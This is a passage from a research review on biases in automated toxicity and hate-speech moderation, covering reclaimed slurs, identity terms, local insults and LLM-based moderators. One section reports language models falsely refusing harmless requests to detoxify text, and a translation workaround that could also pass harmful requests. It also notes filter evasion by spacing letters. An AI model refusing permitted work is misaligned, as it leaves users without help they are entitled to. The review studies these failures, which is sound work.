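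Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, with the highest agreement for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every value was negative, and the highest was 0.04. The guard model WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts, though its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

These figures don't show how far the systems fall short of a competent person. The community raters agreed no more often than chance on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, so the majority view of so few people is an unreliable standard. The raters were also told to assume that the author was a member of the community, while the basic prompt gave the models no information about the author. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the majority label hides disagreement and that their results show general patterns, not precise performance. The models, which included GPT-4o and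 Llama 3, were also about two years old by the time of the audit.

A second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume the author was a member of the community. This brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system closer to the community's judgement, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The models also used the new definitions to justify opposite decisions. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations for calling the n-word derogatory.

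ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, allows a more direct test because it takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

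Much of the effect was therefore like raising the threshold for flagging a post. ShieldGemma's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit, mainly because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts and most posts in the collection were reclaimed. A system that called every post reclaimed would have scored 0.74. On a forum where most uses were hostile, the same change in policy could do more harm than good.

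### Finding out who is speaking

The least controversial remedy is to use raters who know the dialect or community. Speakers of African American English can recognise "his ass" as a pronoun, and members of a community know more of the friendly uses of a slur. Their judgements can correct labels like those in the first row of the invented forum's table. When raters disagree, developers can train the classifier on the share who object instead of the majority label. But that share still describes only the text, so the classifier will give the same words the same score whether a friend or a stranger wrote them.

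The surrounding conversation can supply some of the missing information about the speaker. If two people have exchanged jokes for an hour, a slur between them probably means something different from the same slur in a first message to a stranger. A platform that hosts the conversation already has this information and doesn't need to guess anyone's race or sexuality to use it. Evidence that using the conversation helps is still limited, since the IYKYK raters and the systems in Chance and Chang's audit were given single posts.

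Information about the speaker seems to change language models' judgements. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o took an author's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human raters did. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared several models with 1,854 people on simulated posts that varied the slur and the user's demographics. The larger models came close to human judgement, though biases about words and groups remained. GPT-4o may therefore have done poorly in Chance and Chang's audit partly because it lacked information about the speaker. However, the studies used different people as their standard, and a model that agrees with the general public may still disagree with the community a slur targets.

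Some authors state their identity in the post itself. In one Italian post in the MultiPRIDE collection, the author begins by saying that they are disabled and queer, using a reclaimed slur for the second. A classifier can use such a statement without building a profile of the author. Most posts contain nothing so explicit, so developers may be tempted to infer identity from other clues. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, describe a system with one part trained to estimate from posts and profiles how likely an author is to belong to the LGBTQ+ community. They state that they don't endorse the system as a tool for identifying or exposing anyone, but a different owner could use its estimates that way.

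Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. The objection is strong for sexuality, since a leaked guess could endanger someone even if it was wrong. The guesses are also unreliable. In Sap and colleagues' data, the estimated probability of African American English correlated at only 0.21 with authors' self-reported race. People find the task hard too. For their dataset *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) asked 33 volunteers about sentences containing queer slang. On a scale like kappa's, the volunteers' agreement with the main annotator was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group. A moderation system that relied on such guesses would fail group members whose writing lacks the expected signals, and an abuser could imitate those signals.

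Chance and Chang suggest automating only the decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers, under policies that the affected communities help write. This avoids storing guesses about identity, but it costs more. Reviewers would also need to see the conversation, because the community members who judged isolated posts for IYKYK often disagreed about what the posts meant.

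## Does the same fix act differently on different kinds of word?

Group names and insults seem to need different fixes, but most of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that used different data and classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues tested this more directly by sorting words according to how a toxicity classifier responds to them, applying the same three fixes to all of them, and measuring the effect on each kind separately.

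### Sorting words by how the score moves

They scored 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines with Perspective API instead of asking people to label them. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually frequent in the tweets with toxic scores. Most of these would have been swear words used everywhere, so they kept only those that were also more frequent in that country's toxic tweets than in a balanced pool from all seven. The lists, which ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India, contain local insults such as "presstitutes", an Indian word for journalists that joins "press" and "prostitutes", but also "muslims" and "journalism".

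The researchers wrote 33 template sentences about a "person" to find out which of these words raise the score themselves. Their scores ranged from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". The researchers replaced "person" with each word in turn and recorded all 33 new scores. Other researchers had averaged the changes in score into one number per word, but the separate scores also show whether a word matters more in mild sentences or harsh ones. They reasoned that a harmless word should leave every score unchanged and a highly offensive word should raise them all.

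A clustering algorithm then grouped words with similar sets of scores. The researchers settled on four clusters after inspecting the results for three to six:

| Cluster | What happens to the template scores | Examples from India |
|---|---|---|
| Group names | they rise, most of all in the middle of the range | "muslim", "hindu", "feminist", "women" |
| Strong insults | they all rise to a very high level | "morons", "bastards", "scumbag" |
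| Weakly recognised words | they rise in mild sentences but hardly at all in harsh ones | "presstitute", "bigot", "filthy" |
| Words with no effect | they barely move | "journalist", "wife", "congi" |

The cluster of words with no effect includes both harmless words that the classifier handles well and offensive words that it hasn't learned, such as "Congi", a slur for supporters of the Congress Party. The cluster of group names is also mixed, since it includes "jihadi" and "sexy".

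The researchers take the rise for group names as a sign of unwanted bias, and in plain statements it clearly is. "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17 and "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74. But the rise was largest for templates in the middle of the range, which include "I really dislike person" and "These people are ruining our city". Many readers would object more to dislike of Muslims than to dislike of one person, so part of that rise is probably justified.

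### Checking the clusters with local raters

To see whether people in each country agreed with this reading of the clusters, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters per country, except in Jamaica, where they failed to recruit anyone. Each rater sorted 60 words into "inoffensive", "sometimes offensive", "highly offensive" and "don't know this word". Ten of the 60 were control words, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got more than three wrong. This produced five ratings for each of 250 words per country.

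They expected raters to find group names about as inoffensive as the words with no effect, and the weakly recognised words more offensive than either. The ratings largely matched these expectations. In India, the difference between group names and words with no effect was not statistically significant. In every country with ratings, the weakly recognised words were more offensive than those with no effect but less offensive than the strong insults, so the classifier was underrating some real insults.

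Nigeria was the exception, as raters there found the words in the group-name cluster more offensive than those with no effect, and even slightly more offensive than the weakly recognised ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people inside a community can judge words differently from outsiders, which is why their views are needed. How the words were clustered may also have contributed to the result. In Nigeria, the group-name cluster contained "junkie" and "maggot" along with "feminist" and "africans", while "nigerians" was among the weakly recognised words. If the algorithm put insults and group names together, raters could find the cluster offensive on average without finding any group name offensive.

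The raters also judged words in isolation, and the Indian raters probably overrepresented middle-class and upper-caste views. The check supports the clusters as a rough guide, but a developer would still need to review each word before acting on it.

### Three fixes on one classifier

Ghosh and colleagues had no access to Perspective API's training data, so they couldn't retrain it. They trained a classifier of their own on the public Civil Comments data, starting from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their method for finding words picked out 150 for this classifier, all of which it had also picked out for Perspective API. They kept the 120 that occurred in at least ten toxic and ten harmless comments, and tried three fixes:

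- *Deletion* removes every training comment that contains one of the words.
- *Replacement* keeps those comments but puts a blank token where the word was.
- *Balancing* takes the finished classifier and trains it further on comments in which each word appears equally often with both labels.

They used five measures of bias, which Borkan and colleagues had devised. Three of them are versions of AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and they differ in which comments they compare:

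- The first compares toxic and harmless comments that both contain the word.
- The *false-positive metric* compares harmless comments that contain the word with toxic comments that don't. It is low when the word pushes harmless comments above real abuse.
- The *false-negative metric* compares toxic comments that contain the word with harmless comments that don't. It is low when the classifier underrates abuse that contains the word.

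The last two measures are gaps in score between comments with and without the word, one for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. A gap of zero means that neither group tends to score higher. A gap of 0.25 among harmless comments means that a comment with the word scores higher than one without it about 75 per cent of the time.

Averaged over all 120 words, none of the fixes changed the false-positive metric or the gap among harmless comments much. The false-positive metric started at 0.88, rose to 0.90 with balancing, and fell to 0.86 with deletion and replacement. The gap started at 0.25 and ended between 0.24 and 0.26. Balancing lowered the classifier's overall F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.69, but replacement lowered it to 0.63 and deletion to 0.60. Overall AUC fell by at most 0.02, so the classifier could still rank comments well, and a new threshold might recover some of the lost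 F1.

The averages hide large differences between the clusters. For the false-positive metric, where higher is better, the results were:

| Cluster | Before | Deletion | Replacement | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group names | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Strong insults | 0.71 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Weakly recognised words | 0.83 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Words with no effect | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |

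Deletion and replacement therefore moved group names and strong insults in opposite directions. This is the study's best evidence that a fix can help with one kind of word and do harm with another.

The gains from balancing are harder to interpret because the clusters started from different levels. Strong insults were 0.29 short of a perfect score, and balancing closed about 38 per cent of that gap. Group names were only 0.10 short, and balancing closed about 10 per cent of the gap. Group names therefore improved less even relative to their room for improvement, although a change of 0.01 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

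A classifier can have a high false-positive metric and still treat group names unfairly. Among harmless comments, the gap for group names was 0.27, so a comment with a group name got a higher toxicity score than one without it about 77 per cent of the time. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the comments, since people often mention Muslims or feminists in heated arguments that raters find close to toxic. Still, debiasing methods are meant largely to help with words like these, and none reduced the gap by more than 0.01.

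### What happened to the insults

The gain for insults is welcome, even though a classifier should react to "moron", because the false-positive metric covers only comments that contain the word and were rated harmless. At 0.71, the classifier often scored these comments above real abuse, which is the mistake it makes when it treats an insult as enough to make a comment toxic.

For strong insults, deletion lowered the first AUC, which compares comments containing the word with each other, by 0.05, and the false-negative metric by 0.04. It left the classifier no training examples from which to learn when such a word is an insult. Balancing raised the first AUC by 0.01 and lowered the false-negative metric by only 0.01. It keeps the words and their surroundings in the training data and gives more influence to the scarce harmless uses. Balancing therefore looks safer for insults here than the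 results of training against swear words on the Founta tweets would suggest, although Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many insulting comments each version missed at a fixed threshold.

### Why group names resisted the fixes

After deletion, the classifier was trained on no labelled comments containing the listed words, yet it still gave comments with those words higher toxicity scores. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT probably brought the bias with it from its original training on general text. This is more direct evidence of bias from pretraining than the experiments with imagined authors, but the toxicity labels could still be the source. DistilBERT represents related words in similar ways, so a classifier could learn from comments about "islamic" law or "mosques" that the subject signals toxicity, and apply that to "muslim" too. The bias would then come from the labels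 and spread to "muslim" through similarities learned in pretraining.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Ramponi and Tonelli, who reduced false positives on four platforms by masking identity terms. But they left offensive words in place, while Ghosh and colleagues removed both insults and group names. Without insults to learn from, their classifier may have relied more on the topics that go with group names. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different data and measures, but removing only the group names could test it.

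Every version of Ghosh and colleagues' classifier applied one method to all 120 words, so they never tested a separate fix for each kind of word. Their results show that a uniform fix has uneven effects, which is a good reason to try separate ones, but they can't show that separate fixes would work better. The researchers say more work is needed to find out which methods suit which associations.

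### Offensive words that a classifier has missed

The experiment also did not test offensive words that are missing from the training data, because it included only words that occurred in at least 20 comments. The clearest example is "madarchod", which scored 0.10 in a sentence where its English equivalent scored 0.97. Another is "presstitutes". A tweet accusing "presstitutes" of telling only one side of the story scored 0.18, while the same tweet about "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71.

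Deleting, replacing or balancing a word can't help if the classifier has never learned what the word means. Someone has to notice the gap and supply the missing information. The method of Ghosh and colleagues can find such words, but only when they appear alongside abuse that the classifier already detects. If people mostly use a new insult in tweets with no other offensive words, those tweets get low toxicity scores and the method misses the insult.

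Support for a language clearly affects the scores. The Mexican Spanish insult "pendejo" was in the cluster of strong insults, but "eediat", a Jamaican spelling of "idiot", had almost no effect on the scores.

The figure of 0.10 for "madarchod" comes from Perspective API in 2021. Jigsaw rebuilt the system the following year, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes training data that include labelled comments in Hindi written with Latin letters. On other comments of this kind, two versions of the new model scored 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. An older type of model trained on the same training data scored 0.83, so the choice of model mattered as well as the labels. Perspective API's *How it Works* lists Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among the supported languages.

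However, these scores may be weak evidence about local insults. Jigsaw took comments that clients had sent to the service and translated them into several languages, and a translated comment needn't contain the words that Hindi speakers would have chosen. Lees and colleagues don't report a new score for "madarchod".

### Labelled examples from the right place

Better evidence that local examples matter comes from Singapore. Many people there speak Singlish, a form of English with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. One Singlish slur for Indian people is "ceca", the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) argues that models built around Western usage are unlikely to understand such words. A classifier also has to learn that the same initials are harmless in a discussion of trade policy.

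Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 texts from Singaporean forums. Half came from discussions likely to contain abuse, because they dealt with controversial topics or included offensive words, and half were a random sample of the rest. The random half guards against the problem that made "football" a sign of abuse in the Waseem tweets. Three language models labelled the texts, using instructions that defined common offensive slang. The best classifier trained on these labels beat Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard on Singlish texts.

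The follow-up measured the contribution of the local data more directly. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, trained the same kind of classifier on different sources and compared the average F1:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| public English datasets | 45.3% |
| Singaporean comments | 80.3% |
| both | 81.5% |

The 35-point difference covers every kind of unsafe text the classifier looks for, including sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, so missed slurs account for only part of it. Tan and colleagues also used a language model to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, which made the classifier worse. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the model had lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. That is a reason to be cautious about the translated comments in Jigsaw's evaluation too.

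Local data solve only part of the problem. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) found that further pretraining and training on Nigerian tweets were key to detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. But they estimate that moderators would still have to review about ten thousand flagged tweets a day to deal with 60 per cent of hateful tweets.

### Word lists

Labelling thousands of texts takes time, and a list of local insults is quicker to write. Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, compared a fixed set of words and patterns with Detoxify, an English toxicity classifier, on Hinglish posts:

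| | Detoxify | Words and patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts with English profanity that it caught | 98.5% | 5.6% |
| Abusive posts with Hindi slurs in Latin letters that it caught | 6.7% | 54.4% |
| Harmless slang or quoted abuse that it flagged | 62.8% | 5.5% |

When the list flagged a post with a Hindi slur, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the researchers used a similar list to pick out the posts with slurs, the 54.4 per cent figure overstates how well the list works. But Detoxify's 6.7 per cent shows that a classifier can catch very little in one language and nearly everything in another.

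They then built a classifier that learns from the surrounding text how much weight to give Detoxify, the list, and a third system for Indian languages. On posts with explicit slurs, its macro F1 was 0.739, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used the text alone. On Romanised Hindi in general, it did no better than the text-only classifier, scoring 0.768 compared with 0.770.

A list also brings back the problem of treating a word as enough to make a sentence toxic. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs of Hinglish sentences in which one calls a woman a slur and the other says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. A rule that flags the slur gets exactly half of these sentences right. The best of the simple classifiers they trained labelled 93 per cent of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82 per cent of the pairs. A frontier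 language model made no mistakes, though the sentences follow a few dozen templates and real posts are less uniform.

Many words on such lists also have ordinary meanings. For *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) combined nine published lists of abusive words and looked up the entries in Wiktionary. Of the 6,696 words that remained after an initial clean-up, at least 2,503 (37 per cent) had both an offensive meaning and a neutral one, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A list that records only the words will flag harmless text about weather or tools, and it will miss any insult coined after its publication.

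Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, maintains a more informative list, with more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. According to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), each entry records how severe the slur is, what makes it a problem, and whether people use it casually. A developer could use those details to decide how much weight a word deserves, but not to determine what it means in a particular post.

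Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, give that decision to a language model. Their system searches a text for listed words, and the model uses descriptions of each word's offensive and harmless meanings to choose which applies. The model also searches for hate speech without the list, and the system flags a text if either search finds something. In English, the model alone found 76 per cent of the hateful tweets, the list with descriptions found 29 per cent, and the two together found 89 per cent. Precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, was 92 or 93 per cent with or without the list. For a smaller model, adding the list raised the share of hateful tweets found in French from 53 to 73 per cent, also with almost no loss of precision. In English, the smaller model gained only 4 points, and its precision fell from 87 to 82 per cent.

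### Insults that are still new

Even a good list goes out of date when an ordinary word acquires a new meaning. On the Chinese internet, "Android" can be an insult for someone seen as poor or lacking taste, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 974 such terms and tested classifiers on 490 toxic sentences that contained them. Perspective API flagged 5.9 per cent of the sentences, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged 62.1 per cent.

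They then trained the same model to search the web for an unfamiliar term before deciding, and it caught 92.9 per cent. A version trained on the labelled examples without the search reached 87.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the examples. The search helped more with terms that the original model hadn't known, raising the share it caught from 85.2 to 94.1 per cent. It also corrected some explanations in which the model had called a sentence toxic but misunderstood the insult.

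The test may overstate the benefit of searching. Cui and colleagues counted a term as toxic if the first page of search results showed a toxic meaning, so searching gave the model the same kind of evidence they had used to choose the terms. An insult that only a small group understands might not appear in the results. Finding an offensive meaning also doesn't show whether the writer intended it, since people still use "Android" to talk about phones. The test set contained 134 harmless sentences with new terms, far fewer than the toxic ones, whereas on a real platform most sentences would be harmless.

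## Does the distinction still matter when large language models moderate?

Jigsaw will switch off Perspective API on December 31, 2026. Its closure notice cites advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Platforms are turning to large language models instead, according to Chance and Chang. A platform writes its rules in ordinary language and sends them to the model with each comment, and the model checks whether the comment breaks them. ROOST, an organisation that supports free online safety tools, calls this "bring your own policy" in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. The platform can then change its rules by editing a document. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model made for reading policies, points out that a system built for one set of rules becomes obsolete when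 those rules change.

Most of the repairs described so far change a classifier's training data or the way it is trained. A platform that rents a language model usually controls neither, so it can't add harmless comments containing "gay" to the training set or penalise the word's weight. It can instead reword the policy, put examples in the prompt, and move the threshold if the model gives scores. It can also fine-tune some models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

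Language models may also have inherited some of Perspective API's biases. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training text for language models. They argue that this filtering removes a disproportionate share of African American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs, because Perspective API flags too much of this text, and that the resulting models understand these communities less well. They did not measure the effect on moderation, but a model trained on fewer harmless uses of a word has less chance to learn that the word is harmless.

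### Flagged comments without an offensive word

Wang and colleagues studied over-sensitive moderation by giving eleven language models 30,000 harmless comments from the Civil Comments data, which readers had posted on English-language news sites. Every model flagged a larger share of the comments that contained an offensive term than of those that didn't. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. Newer models had overtaken all of them by the end of 2026.

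The researchers also tested GPT-4o on two other datasets: SBIC, which has labels for offensiveness, and IsHate, which has labels for hate speech. They asked it whether each comment was toxic, yes or no. Their counts give these rates:

| Dataset | Harmless comments flagged, with an offensive term | Harmless comments flagged, without one | Share of false positives without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |
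| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| all three | 50% | 7% | 42% |

Wang and colleagues describe the overall share in the last column as "roughly half", but it varies widely between datasets. The 73 per cent for IsHate is probably too high. An insult that attacks no protected group can be toxic without being hate speech, so GPT-4o may have been right about some of the comments counted as errors. Civil Comments is a fairer test because it labels toxicity. In that dataset, harmless comments with an offensive term were about nine times as likely to be flagged as those without one. Most false positives still had no such term, because harmless comments without one were about twenty times as common.

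To look for other cues, the researchers used the scenarios that three models had imagined for short, wrongly flagged comments without offensive terms. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined someone in a heated forum debate. The researchers measured whether the imagined scenario was closer to a topic than the comment itself was:

g = cos(E(t), E(s)) − cos(E(t), E(c))

Here t is a topic, s the scenario and c the comment. E turns each into a list of numbers, and cos is the cosine similarity between two lists. For each topic, they subtracted the share of false positives with a negative g from the share with a positive g. They did the same for harmless comments that the model had passed, and compared the two results. If a model adds politics to its scenarios whatever the comment, politics will score highly in both groups and the difference will be small. A large difference means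 that the topic is particularly associated with false positives.

Debate, conspiracy and politics showed large differences, and race showed much smaller ones. The pattern was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo than in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors. Wang and colleagues don't treat the scenarios as the reasons for the models' outputs. Some of the errors may not be errors, since the published examples of harmless comments include one about "knuckle dragging hunters", which many readers would find rude.

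The researchers therefore ran a more direct test. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", and counted how many comments each model now flagged:

| Topic and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "something", "someone" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
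| politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The comments were identical in every row, so the introduction caused the differences, apart from some random variation. These differences are small. For GPT-4, mentioning politics and a politician added 13 false positives in 5,000 comments. The test changed the speaker along with the topic. With a Democrat speaking about politics, GPT-4 flagged no more comments than with the neutral introduction, so the topic alone can't explain the results.

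Still, a correlated feature can evidently be a topic or a setting rather than a word in the comment. A list of identity terms won't catch this kind of cue, and topics are among the patterns UNMASK can't find. An auditor can test for it without access to the model's training data by changing the introduction.

### Slurs on Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming site, has a tool called AutoMod that uses machine learning to hold back chat messages. Streamers choose categories and a level of strictness instead of writing a policy. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod about 107,000 messages from four datasets through private channels. With the discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod blocked 22 per cent of the hateful messages and 16 per cent of the harmless ones. On two datasets of mostly veiled hate speech, it caught only 6 and 7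 per cent.

AutoMod seemed to react mainly to slurs and swear words. The researchers used a language model to check the hateful messages it missed, and the model found no swear word in about 90 per cent of them. They then took 110 missed messages that contained no slur and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. All 110 were then blocked. Both versions of each message were hateful, so AutoMod should have blocked the originals too. It may not have blocked all the edited messages itself, because Twitch seems to discard messages with certain slurs before they reach AutoMod.

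A slur is good evidence of hate, but Twitch's AutoMod relied almost entirely on slurs, which also made it easy to evade. It blocked every test sentence that contained one of 50 sensitive phrases in its normal spelling. It blocked only 22 per cent when the researchers put spaces inside the offensive words, and 4 per cent when they replaced some letters with asterisks.

AutoMod also blocked most of the harmless uses tested. The researchers chose 20 phrases that were sensitive but not slurs, and had GPT-4o use them in educational, supportive or neutral sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly means to empower or show affection. The sentences included a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely, and another in which women proudly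 call themselves "bitches". The errors therefore involved correlated words in some sentences and causal words in others. The percentages are a poor guide to how much supportive speech Twitch blocks overall, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases likely to cause trouble.

Shukla and colleagues gave language models Twitch's written guidelines and a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models did better than AutoMod, which is a reason to expect progress from models that read policies. But the researchers tested the slur replacements and the supportive sentences only on AutoMod, so the comparison doesn't show whether the language models still let single words decide the label.

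### Refusing to clean up a text

Whether a word is causal depends on the decision the model has to make. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models toxic texts and asked them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. This request is harmless whatever the text contains, so every refusal is a mistake. "Idiot" can make a comment toxic, but its probability of sufficiency for making this request harmful is zero. Even an insult should therefore count as only a correlated word for this decision.

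The models refused 3 to 32 per cent of the requests, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures include answers that rewrote the text but added a moral lecture. Another language model, Phi-4, identified the refusals, and two human annotators mostly agreed with it on a sample of 200.

Swear words appeared in about 60 per cent of the refused texts from one dataset, 50 per cent from another, and 20 per cent from HateXplain, which had the highest refusal rates. Im and colleagues conclude that swearing matters less than how toxic the text is overall. The percentages alone don't establish this, because they don't show how common swear words were in each dataset as a whole. If 10 per cent of all HateXplain texts contained a swear word, then 20 per cent among the refusals would mean that texts with swear words were more than twice as likely to be refused as texts without them. If 30 per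 cent did, texts with swear words would be less likely to be refused. The figures still show that many refusals had some other trigger.

For the groups mentioned, the researchers made the necessary comparison. They divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts, so a ratio above 1 means that the models refused such texts unusually often:

| What the text mentions | Ratio |
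|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Race and sexual orientation also had ratios above 1. Politics appears in these results and in the false positives of Wang and colleagues, though the two studies tested different tasks. But the ratios are correlations, and the refused texts also scored higher for toxicity on average. If attacks on nationalities were harsher than attacks on women, that could explain part of the difference. Im and colleagues did not swap one group for another in the same text, which would have separated the effect of the group mentioned from the effect of the text's toxicity.

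The researchers lowered GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 11.8 to 1.1 per cent by translating the HateXplain texts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them, and translating the results back into English. They suspect that the models are less sensitive to toxicity in Chinese. If so, the method doesn't make the model better at identifying harmless requests, and it could also help harmful requests get through.

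### Newer tests

Older classifiers still have trouble with "gay". *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several of them on texts written by language models. Perspective API flagged 595 texts about gay people as hate speech, but only 87 of them were hateful. One of the wrongly flagged texts was about being glad to be gay. All but one of the other detectors also did badly on texts about gay people.

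Newer language models seem to handle such sentences much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports tests of models including GLM and MiniMax. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. This gap seems to come more from wording than from bias against the group, because 8 of the 13 false positives contained reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the group, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero.

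The models were still more likely to miss the same hateful sentence when it named one group than when it named another. Some of these gaps in false negatives may be justified, where the sentence relies on a stereotype about one group. Otherwise, the group's name is still a learned cue that affects the decision, but its effect now appears in missed attacks rather than in flagged harmless statements.

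Causal words still caused false positives too. MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations identified the text as quoting someone but still treated the derogatory phrase as sufficient reason to flag it.

These results cover only a few models and one kind of test. No one seems to have published repeats of the topic introductions, the Twitch slur replacements or the rewriting requests on the strongest models in use at the end of 2026, which may do much better.

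### Repairs without the training data

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the policy. For "gay", it might state that naming a group is not a violation, and for "idiot", that an insult is a violation only when someone aims it at another person. The words need different sentences because the model should disregard "gay" as a cue but use "idiot" with more context.

Models don't reliably follow such instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety policy and asked them to classify requests to chatbots. They then changed the policy. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sex, and another banned even neutral information about sensitive subjects. The new rules should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the models changed only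 about 5 per cent. Removing the original policy hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests the models had mostly been applying standards learned in training.

The models could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with those standards. Most made no mistakes under a policy that banned only ball sports. Alloula and colleagues also replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, which more than doubled how often the models adapted to the changed policies. A platform could try the same with "toxic" and "not toxic", though nobody seems to have tested this on single words in online comments.

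A policy change can also have the wrong effect. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory uses. Anyone adding a sentence about "gay" or "idiot" to a policy therefore needs to test it on toxic comments as well as harmless ones.

Explaining a word works better when it is unfamiliar to the model. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and unrelated explanations did no noticeable harm. Such explanations could help with local insults such as "presstitutes". They are less promising for "gay", since explaining familiar words had little effect.

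A platform could also include examples in the prompt, labelling "my gay neighbours are coming to dinner" as allowed, "you idiot" as a violation, and "I was an idiot to leave my umbrella on the train" as allowed. None of these studies tested whether such examples correct how a model treats "gay" or "idiot". Chance and Chang cite research in which changing the order of the examples affected a model's answers, so a platform would have to try several versions.

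Thresholds need a model that gives scores. In a second version of their GPT-4o test, Wang and colleagues asked for a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. Their counts for the three datasets show what happens when a moderator flags only ratings of 4 or more instead of 3 or more:

| Harmless comments | Flagged at 3 or more | Flagged at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 73% | 32% |
| Without one | 16% | 2% |

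The higher threshold removed 88 per cent of the false positives without an offensive term, but only 57 per cent of those with one. Raising the threshold therefore helps most with harmless comments that the model rates as mildly suspicious, perhaps because of their topic, and less when the model treats an offensive word as strong evidence. The test contained only harmless comments, so it doesn't show how much abuse the higher threshold would miss.

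Platforms with enough labelled comments can still train a model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open models that reason through a written policy, and reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models to developers with fewer examples. Fine-tuning a language model on labelled comments makes the earlier fixes possible again, such as adding harmless mentions of a group or collecting pairs of comments that differ only in the target of an insult. It also brings back their risks, because a badly chosen set of comments can teach a language model that "football" is abusive, as it did with older classifiers.

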